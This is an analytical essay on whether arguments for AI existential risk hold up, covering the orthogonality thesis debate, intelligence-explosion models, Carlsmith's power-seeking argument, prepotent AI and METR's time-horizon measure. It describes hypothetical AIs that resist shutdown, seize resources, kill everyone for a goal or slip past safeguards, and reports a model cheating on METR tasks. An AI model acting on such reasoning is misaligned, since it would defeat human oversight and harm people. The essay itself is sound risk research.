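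The human example shows that intelligent agents can change their goals, but not that they must or that their new goals will be better. The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that more or less any combination of intelligence and goal is possible, so a counterexample would have to be a goal that no highly intelligent agent could keep.

### Using instrumental intelligence throughout

Müller and Cannon doubt the control premise when both premises use instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo plays Go better than people but isn't dangerous. However well a chess program plays, it can't plan to protect its electricity supply, because it deals only with the board. Müller and Cannon call the set of things a system treats as relevant its *frame*.

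They discuss a hypothetical chess computer from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose goal is to maximise its chess performance. The computer realises that it would do better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and nobody switching it off. It might even conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to achieve its goal. To reach these conclusions, it has to reason about things beyond the game of chess.

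Müller and Cannon regard this ability to change frames as a feature of general intelligence. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child can decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. They ask why a machine that can work out that its power supply is relevant to chess would not also realise that reflecting on its goals is relevant. In their view, any system with intelligence broad enough to make it an existential risk could also question its goal.

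Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier has an order and looks for good ways to carry it out. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose one battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon think that describing both activities as "problem-solving" misses this difference.

But the general in this example is still reasoning about means. Losing the battle serves the goal of winning the war, which the general hasn't questioned. Asking whether the war is just is a different activity, and a general could be superb at strategy without ever doing it. Omohundro's computer also acts outside the game only to play better chess. Both examples show that instrumental reasoning can use a very wide frame, which weakens the claim that a wide frame brings reflection on final goals.

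Müller and Cannon's last illustration is a vastly improved Go program, AlphaGo+++. They list fourteen thoughts and suggest that the standard argument has to make four of them accessible to the program and the other ten inaccessible. These are some of them in paraphrase:

| Accessible | Not accessible |
|---|---|
| I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose | It is more honourable to win by playing better |
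| I can't win if someone turns me off | Some things matter more than my winning at Go |
| Dominating the world would help me reach my goals | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights |
| Killing everyone would improve my chances | Killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal |

They think the line between the two groups is arbitrary.

They also consider rescuing the argument by assuming that no goal is better than any other. An agent reflecting on its goals would then have nothing to discover, and the orthogonality thesis could hold even for general intelligence. But they say that people who warn of extinction could then call it bad only by their own ethics, and would have no way to discuss the matter with anyone who disagreed.

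Alternatively, a machine might understand what is right without having any motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon allow that this may be possible, but say that the claim needs a substantial defence and that the argument would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. The last point is odd, because a machine that understands ethics perfectly and makes paperclips anyway combines great intelligence with a bad goal, and the orthogonality thesis is the claim that such combinations are possible.

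### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample. Ethical reasoning is not an obvious counterexample, because a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would still have to deal with people, and it could predict and persuade them better if it understood what they thought was right.

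He separates two meanings of "accessible" to answer the question about the Go program's thoughts. A statement is *weakly accessible* to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and *strongly accessible* if the machine can also conclude that it is true. All fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them and a superintelligence can consider anything people can.

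Strong accessibility depends on whether the statement is true. For example, greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Häggström says that for a machine whose only goal is winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. Killing everyone without changing the number of wins therefore has zero utility, and the machine would be mistaken to conclude otherwise.

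One could instead define negative utility as more violations of the Ten Commandments, or as a lower total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine could then agree that killing everyone has negative utility but have no reason to care. So the division between the two groups of thoughts is principled. The accessible thoughts are about what would help the program win, and most of the others would change its behaviour only if it already cared about something besides winning.

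Häggström also considers four ways a machine might fail to improve its goals. He rules out an inability to reflect on them, since ethics is a domain of interest and a superintelligence must be good at it. He also rules out adopting a new goal without acting on it, because in AI a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a machine would reflect on its final goals, which might depend on its design, but he expects it would rarely or never revise them, except in some unusual cases.

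His reason is that the machine could only judge a new goal by its present one. For example, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would evaluate a switch to preserving ecosystems by how many paperclips would result. Keeping its present goal would nearly always result in more, so it would keep that goal.

In one unusual case, a more powerful machine threatens to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker agrees, the other machine will make and maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker changes its goal because this leads to more paperclips.

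Häggström suggests that people change their goals because they are confused about what they want, whereas the machine's fixed goal shows clarity and resolve. The closest human equivalent he offers is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. This example partly undermines his claim, because many addicts wish they didn't want the drug, and few people would call their single-mindedness clear thinking. His argument can do without the claim, since it requires only that a very capable machine could have a stable goal, whether or not the machine would be wiser than a person.

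### Whether skill at reaching goals includes keeping them

A later argument by Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenges Häggström's explanation of why a machine would keep its goal. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means that the goal requires. A machine that deletes its paperclip goal stops making paperclips, but by then it no longer has that goal. So, they argue, it never fails to take the means required by a goal it has.

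When the machine decides whether to delete its goal of making paperclips, it still has that goal. If it is built to choose whichever action it expects to produce the most paperclips, it will usually rate deleting the goal as a very bad option. Häggström's argument therefore works for a machine that maximises in this way, but less well for an agent that pursues whatever goals it has at the moment without counting the loss of a goal against an action.

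Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* partly supports Häggström. Using decision theory, Gallow finds that even when an agent's basic desires are chosen at random, instrumental rationality biases the agent towards choices that preserve those desires, though it doesn't guarantee such choices.

If Southan and colleagues are right, being very intelligent in the instrumental sense, that is, very good at reaching goals, doesn't ensure that a machine will keep a harmful goal. But it also gives the machine no reason to replace that goal with a better one, so their objection does little to restore Müller and Cannon's hope that reflection would make a machine safe.

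### What Häggström concedes about moral realism

Häggström accepts that his reasoning could fail if three claims are all true: objective moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, a superintelligent paperclip maker would discover that its goal was wrong and give it up.

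He also admits to some circularity. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why the machine couldn't see that another goal was worthier and switch to it. Häggström had answered that such a machine never had paperclips as its final goal, but something like "make paperclips until I find something worthier to do". This answer assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the Tall Order denies.

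The essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends the realist side. It argues that something millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would act on this if really rational. After considering objections, its author gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of about 50 per cent.

The weakest part of this argument is the step from knowing to acting. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung addresses this step by considering *moral internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. He points out that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Suppose a professor of moral philosophy gives excellent ethical advice but feels no motivation to follow it.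 Strict internalists can accept that such a professor exists, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements.

The same would be true of a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that the announcement was not a genuine moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting". He cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the claim that would have to connect moral knowledge with action.

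Even if there is an objective morality, it might not protect people. Häggström recalls a possibility Bostrom discussed, that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would rearrange all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström concludes that the standard argument still stands, because a risk is a probability above zero and nobody can be certain of the Tall Order. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if the Tall Order is false and at zero if it is true. If they give the Tall Order a 30 per cent chance of being true, the overall chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent. This reasoning is reasonable as a guide to action, but by the same reasoning almost any argument would stand unless it was certain to be flawed. The size of the risk depends on the 10 per cent, and the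 standard argument doesn't supply that figure.

### The authors' answers

Müller and Cannon's paper also prompted a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where a user called VCM answered critics as a co-author. VCM stressed that the paper claims only that the standard argument fails to establish that AI is an existential risk, not that AI poses no such risk.

One critic asked why a merely instrumental intelligence couldn't improve itself and seize resources to serve its goal. VCM replied that such an intelligence would be "very limited", and that a system would need fairly high generality to be an existential risk, which would rule out orthogonality. This reply restates the dilemma without explaining why generality about means has to extend to final goals. Such an explanation would need a theory of goals and how they relate to one another, and VCM admitted elsewhere in the discussion that the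 authors had none.

Another answer shows where the two sides differ most. VCM wrote that, on the authors' interpretation, the orthogonality thesis means that a system *cannot consider* whether a world with a lot of pleasure is better than one with a lot of pain. But Bostrom's thesis is about which goals an intelligent system can have and doesn't limit what the system can think about. Dung makes the same point in his later reply. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still not want to follow their recommendations.

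Müller and Cannon intended the control premise to mean that superintelligent AI would *definitely* be out of human control. VCM conceded that the argument may not require this. The concession is important because a conclusion about risk requires only that the AI *might* escape human control.

### One definition for both premises

Both premises could define intelligence as skill at achieving goals across a range of situations wide enough to include acting in human society. AlphaGo falls far short of this standard. Omohundro's chess computer might qualify, since it can deal with electricity, money and people whenever they affect its chess.

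This definition removes the shift in meaning that Müller and Cannon object to. A system's reasoning can be both instrumental and general, though they treat the two as alternatives. "Instrumental" describes what the reasoning is for, and "general" describes how many kinds of situation it can handle.

AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, has no way to revise what it is rewarded for. Müller and Cannon mention this as a limitation of AIXI and similar systems, but it also shows that enormous breadth and a fixed goal are compatible in principle. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses AIXI to argue that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, and he argues that such agents are also physically possible. He thinks "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence" for what the orthogonality thesis is about, because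 "intelligence" has too many connotations.

On this definition, the orthogonality thesis is plausible but not true by definition, because a machine might be unable to acquire such wide skill without also acquiring particular goals. Dung cites the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence and values can't be separated in evolved creatures, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

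Evolved creatures are a doubtful guide to machines, which don't have to find food or raise young. Dung points out that developers can train a system to become excellent at maximising almost any score. Programs learning to play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever, and showed no sign of becoming dissatisfied with this as their skill grew. But playing a video game is a narrow skill. Dung leaves open whether developers could choose a system's goal just as freely if they were training it to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

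Gaps in a system's understanding also limit which goals it can pursue well. *The domain of orthogonality* observes that a system without the faculties needed to understand morality can't be very good at pursuing goals that depend on those faculties. The "more or less" in Bostrom's wording therefore has to allow for many exceptions. These exceptions do little to rule out a paperclip maker, since making paperclips doesn't depend on understanding objective moral facts.

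The definition helps the control premise in a different way, because a machine could meet it without being good at everything people do, as long as it was good enough at the things that matter for avoiding control. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity by being superior in some strategically important domains, even if it isn't a superintelligence. No definition of intelligence can settle whether it would succeed, because that also depends on its access to money, computers and equipment, and on how well people had prepared.

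Even if both premises are true, they don't establish how likely the machine is to have a harmful goal. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, and it doesn't show that they are equally likely. Developers also choose their training methods with particular goals in mind.

Writers who expect harm by default usually add that very different goals call for the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that no one has yet stated the claim about power formally in a satisfactory, general way, or given a formal argument for it. It also reports that Gallow accepts that different goals call for some of the same means, but doesn't think seeking power is one of them. The claim may still be true of the machines people actually build, but it needs its own evidence.

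### The tasks that matter for an intelligence explosion

The usual case for the control premise relies on an intelligence explosion, which in Good's version requires only skill at designing machines. Benthall (2015) argues similarly about Bostrom's version in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. He claims that the only domains necessary and sufficient for an explosion are those involved in improving intelligence itself, so success in "virtually all domains" is neither needed nor enough.

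Benthall's own analysis shows that "sufficient" is too strong. He uses Bostrom's simple model, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving the system divided by its *recalcitrance*, or resistance to improvement. A more capable system can contribute more of the effort itself. Growth is therefore exponential if recalcitrance stays the same, but if recalcitrance rises in step with ability, it cancels out the extra effort and growth settles to a steady rate.

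In an invented example, two systems start at 100 on some scale of skill at improving AI. The first has constant recalcitrance, meaning it gets no harder to improve as its skill grows, and it gains 10 per cent each round. The second does get harder to improve, so it gains only 10 points each round. After 50 rounds, the first is at about 11,700 and the second at 600. Both are good at improving AI, but only the first has anything like an intelligence explosion. The second may still pass the best human researchers, and may do so quickly if the rounds are short, so steady growth doesn't make a system harmless.

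Benthall gives reasons to expect recalcitrance to rise. A system may find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. He looks in particular at prediction, which is useful for almost any goal and which he considers part of improving intelligence in any domain. He models a system that starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates these probabilities as data comes in. It could predict better in four ways:

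- *More accurate calculation.* No system can do better than a perfect update.
- *Faster calculation.* The hardware sets the limit.
- *Better starting probabilities.* These are by definition whatever the system believes before it sees any data, so it has no intelligent way to improve them.
- *Better data.* The system has to get this from the world, and the difficulty depends on its surroundings.

He concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very far just by rewriting its own program. It would need better hardware and more data, and if these became harder to get, growth would slow.

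These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show that they are close. A system whose calculations are far from perfect could improve a lot before reaching them. His treatment of the starting probabilities also relies on an idealisation. Engineers regularly compare learning methods and keep those that predict best, and a machine could do the same. In his model this would count as learning from data, but the machine would still end up with a better program. Benthall says the argument isn't decisive.

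The need for hardware and data also adds to the list of relevant tasks. A system that could rewrite its program but couldn't obtain chips or run experiments would depend on people for both. If people helped, it might never need to be good at business or laboratory work itself, but otherwise it would need some of the same abilities it would use to escape control.

Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers", which Benthall quotes, consists of intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. Only the first is by definition about making a system more intelligent. A machine that was extremely good at improving AI, but at nothing else, would be a poor strategist and hacker. It would threaten human control only if it gained those skills or designed a successor that had them.

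## Risk arguments that do without the word "intelligence"

Anyone who thinks advanced AI could be dangerous has in mind some property that would make it dangerous. If they name that property instead of using the word "intelligence", critics can't object that the word changes meaning between premises.

An argument that drops the word "intelligence" has to replace it with more than a new label. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their case doesn't rest on a theory of intelligence. They claim that AI will probably acquire whatever lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities, and that it will at some point surpass people. They compare this to seeing a truck approach without knowing how it works. But "whatever lets humans build rockets" still refers to a general ability, so anyone who doubts that such an ability exists has the same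 reason to doubt the argument. Other writers have specified the dangerous property more exactly.

### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky defined AI by its effects. Writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016, he used *transformative AI* for AI that sets off a change at least as large as the one that followed the invention of farming or the rise of industry. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which AI meets if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

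- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that becomes widely known as the main cause of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or earned over half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

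Karnofsky wanted a broader term than "superintelligence" or "AGI" because AI could transform the world through only a few fields. A system that read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously even if it were poor at most other things.

Readers often underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charts six measures of human power and well-being through recorded history. By these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. People who call AI a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is still far from obvious what it would mean for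 AI advances to cause a change on that scale.

Karnofsky's short definition compares events, so it doesn't require AI to match any human ability. His detailed definition does refer to human scientists and human jobs, but it at least uses the jobs of 2016, so the list doesn't change as AI takes over more work, as it can with OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work". Economists also compare AI with humans. *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* opens by predicting that AI will match or exceed human cognitive abilities in virtually all domains.

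A definition based on effects has a more serious drawback in an argument about risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that AI that took power from all humans would certainly be transformative, but that this is the result people are trying to forecast. Such a definition doesn't identify the features of an AI system that would warn of that result.

### Prepotent AI

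Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define a narrower class within transformative AI. They call an AI system or technology *prepotent* if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions:

- *At least as impactful as humanity.* The effects would be at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
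- *Unstoppable to humanity.* No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all suddenly agreed that they should. Changing its direction doesn't count as stopping it.

Critch and Krueger chose not to start from superintelligence, although they think it is probably possible and plausibly enough to threaten human survival. Bostrom's definition requires more abilities than a system would need to be dangerous. His arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable also seem to assume that it would act roughly like a rational agent, and they wanted to rely less on that assumption. They looked instead for smaller sets of abilities that might be enough:

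- *Technological autonomy* means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at new research and engineering.
- *Replication speed* means making copies and using up the Earth's resources too quickly for people to intervene.
- *Social acumen* means being able to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources.

A virus that kills a large animal illustrates replication speed. The virus isn't more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. It only has to get past the immune system, and the animal dies as a side effect of the virus copying itself.

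The definition of prepotence still refers to humans, because they are the ones who would have to stop the system, so the same machine can be prepotent at one time and not at another. Suppose a self-copying program needs three days to spread too far to be stopped. It could be prepotent if people take a week to isolate their networks, but not if they take a day. Engineers therefore can't tell whether a system is prepotent by testing it alone.

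A prepotent system is also, by definition, one that people couldn't stop, much as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill builds a threat to human control into its definition of superintelligence. Critch and Krueger still have to show that someone could build a prepotent system and that it would do harm. They argue that building one is probably possible, because there is no reason why evolution should have made humans the best possible controllers of their environment. They argue that it would do harm because people can survive only within narrow limits of temperature, air, water and food, while machines can work under the ocean or on Mars. Most large changes to the Earth would push conditions outside one of those limits if they continued long enough.

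This makes an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system very dangerous, but developers don't choose systems arbitrarily. Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much care people take, but they don't estimate those odds.

### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith identifies properties that a system could have before it does any harm:

- *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion or manipulation.
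- *Agentic planning.* The system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Those models are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

AlphaGo plans, but it models only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A thermostat doesn't plan. A language model that writes an excellent business plan isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it chooses its words to promote an objective.

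In his argument, a system that plans and has strategic awareness may have reason to seek power, like Omohundro's hypothetical chess computer. Advanced capability makes the attempt a serious threat.

Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use; (4) some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage; (5) this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. In April 2021, Carlsmith put the probability of the first premise at about 65 per cent and of all six together at about 5 per cent. By May 2022,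 he had raised the overall figure to more than 10 per cent.

The word "intelligence" doesn't appear in any of the premises. Carlsmith uses it in his introduction as shorthand for abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and tells readers who dislike the word to substitute the list. He says he doesn't mean "solving problems" or "achieving objectives".

Two of the three properties are still defined by comparison with humans. Advanced capability means beating the best humans, and a strategically aware system can answer questions about power roughly as well as humans can. But the capability threshold is only a rough guide to danger. A system slightly better than the best hacker might still lose to thousands of defenders, and a million copies of a slightly worse one might win. Carlsmith doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient, and he deliberately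 set his low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening.

Some invented systems show how far the definitions differ:

| System | Transformative? | Prepotent? | All three of Carlsmith's properties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does most of the jobs of 2016 cheaply, and people can switch it off | Very likely | No | Not necessarily |
| Beats the best hackers, makes plans and understands power, but its owners can reliably switch it off | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
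| Makes no plans, but copies itself and strips the Earth of resources faster than anyone can stop it | Yes | Yes | No |

Carlsmith's argument leaves out the danger of the self-copying machine. He says that his argument is only one version of the worry, and he concentrates on power-seeking because a system that doesn't seek power won't resist people's attempts to contain it. That is a good reason to expect most other failures to be easier to correct, but Critch and Krueger's virus shows that something can be hard to contain even if it isn't trying to resist.

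### Relentless, creative resourcefulness

In late 2025, Ray, a user on the forum LessWrong, suggested a less formal substitute in *“Intelligence” → “Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness”*. He writes that he has these qualities in mind when he worries about superintelligent AI taking over. Relentlessness is the ability to keep trying after failing. Resourcefulness is the ability to find many possible resources and use them in unusual ways in new situations. Creativity is the ability to see a situation in an entirely new way that suggests new kinds of approach.

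A commenter thought MIRI's older definition, efficient cross-domain optimization, already covered this. Ray agreed that he wasn't proposing anything new, but thought his version described more of the mechanism and so made it clearer which less general kinds of optimization might be safer. An AI system can do difficult intellectual work by knowing a great deal and spotting useful connections. Ray thought the language models of the time worked mainly this way and were bad at being relentless. He suggested that researchers try to get useful work from systems without much relentlessness, for instance by training many narrow systems and having another system pick the right one for each job.

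He uses Sable, a fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, to show why relentlessness matters. Its developers train Sable to keep trying new approaches to hard problems and to stay within its safeguards. Sable tries new approaches in everything it does, but the safeguards work only for the ways of thinking it had during training. As it develops new ways of thinking about mathematics, some of the safeguards stop working. The story isn't evidence that this would happen, but it describes how a persistent system could get past a safeguard without at first intending to.

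Other commenters replied that developers can easily make a model persist, and that models already got stuck in loops of increasingly hopeless attempts. They thought models mainly lacked *discernment*, the ability to judge which attempts deserve more effort. This is a strong objection, because a program that tries random passwords forever is relentless but nearly harmless. However, adding discernment to the list makes the phrase cover most of what people mean by intelligence.

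Ray's definitions don't mention human ability, although he fears a "superhuman" amount of these qualities. Nobody has a scale for measuring that amount.

### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR does have a scale for a related property, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete on its own. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the *time horizon*. The paper used 170 tasks, mainly in software. One of the shortest, picking out a certain type of file by its name, takes a person three seconds, and one of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours.

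Skilled professionals first attempted most of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that reduces the effect of a few very long ones, as the length *t* of each task. For some tasks they had to rely on estimates. AI systems then attempted each task about eight times. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

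chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

A computer fits *h* and β to the system's results. When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the difference is zero and the curve gives 50 per cent, so *h* is the system's 50 per cent time horizon. The value of β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a system has a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2. The curve gives it a 77 per cent chance on a 15-minute task and a 23 per cent chance on a four-hour one. Its chance reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real systems, whose 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons.

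AI systems usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the system has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

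In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects the trend forward, leaves out models above that limit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR's chart ends with Mythos.

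METR's June 2026 post gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the horizon is meant to measure skill at the assigned work. But a model that finds an unintended way to pass has shown an ability that matters for control, and a single horizon can't represent both that ability and skill at the assigned work.

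The figure also depends on the test conditions. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 other benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning first, and GPT-5.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of only about three minutes.

### Which human's hours

The time horizon does not imply that a system is as intelligent as a person, but its unit is human working time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes this unit as a common currency for very different tasks, but also mentions tasks for which it works badly. AI systems struggle with some simple spatial puzzles and quickly finish other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

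The unit also depends on whose work is timed. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore advises readers to think of its two-hour tasks as two hours' work for a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project.

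Equal increases in human time may not reflect equal increases in ability either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

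Nguyen and Fithian also gave each system an ability score that isn't in minutes or hours, although they used human times to help estimate how hard each task was. After rescaling, the scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons. So researchers can express much the same results without human time, which serves here as a conventional unit, but most readers would find an ability of, say, 1.7 hard to interpret.

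### Predicting systems that nobody has tested

Replacing "intelligence" with a list of abilities makes it harder to predict how a machine will do at tasks outside the list. We would expect a machine that is generally more intelligent than people to do well at tasks nobody has given it, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but superhuman skill at hacking and persuasion gives us no such reason to expect skill at anything else. The essay *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) defends the general concept as the most fruitful way to think about AI so far, and claims that people who think about it differently build worse AI. It adds that the idea of an intelligence explosion only requires intelligence to exist in the fuzzy way that all concepts do.

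Success in building AI is some evidence that a general approach can produce many skills. It is weaker evidence that one can infer a particular system's untested skills from its tested ones, and forecasting danger requires that inference.

One can reply that the general concept never supported such forecasts well. Researchers have found that scores on different benchmarks correlate, but mostly among language models with similar training, so the correlation is weak evidence about a very different kind of system. The time a task takes humans also predicts AI success better in some domains than in others. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that it poorly predicted how well AI systems understood video. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even among animals, greater intelligence doesn't always bring control.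 Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

This reply is convincing about detailed predictions, but people who avoid the word "intelligence" still have to extrapolate. Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that AI would reach a horizon of one month of human work between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship between a task's difficulty and the time it takes humans will stay the same for longer tasks.

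A list can also omit something important. Someone who screened AI systems only for Carlsmith's three properties would approve the self-copying machine in the table. Someone who used a general test of intelligence might approve it too, because it needs very little intelligence to do its damage.
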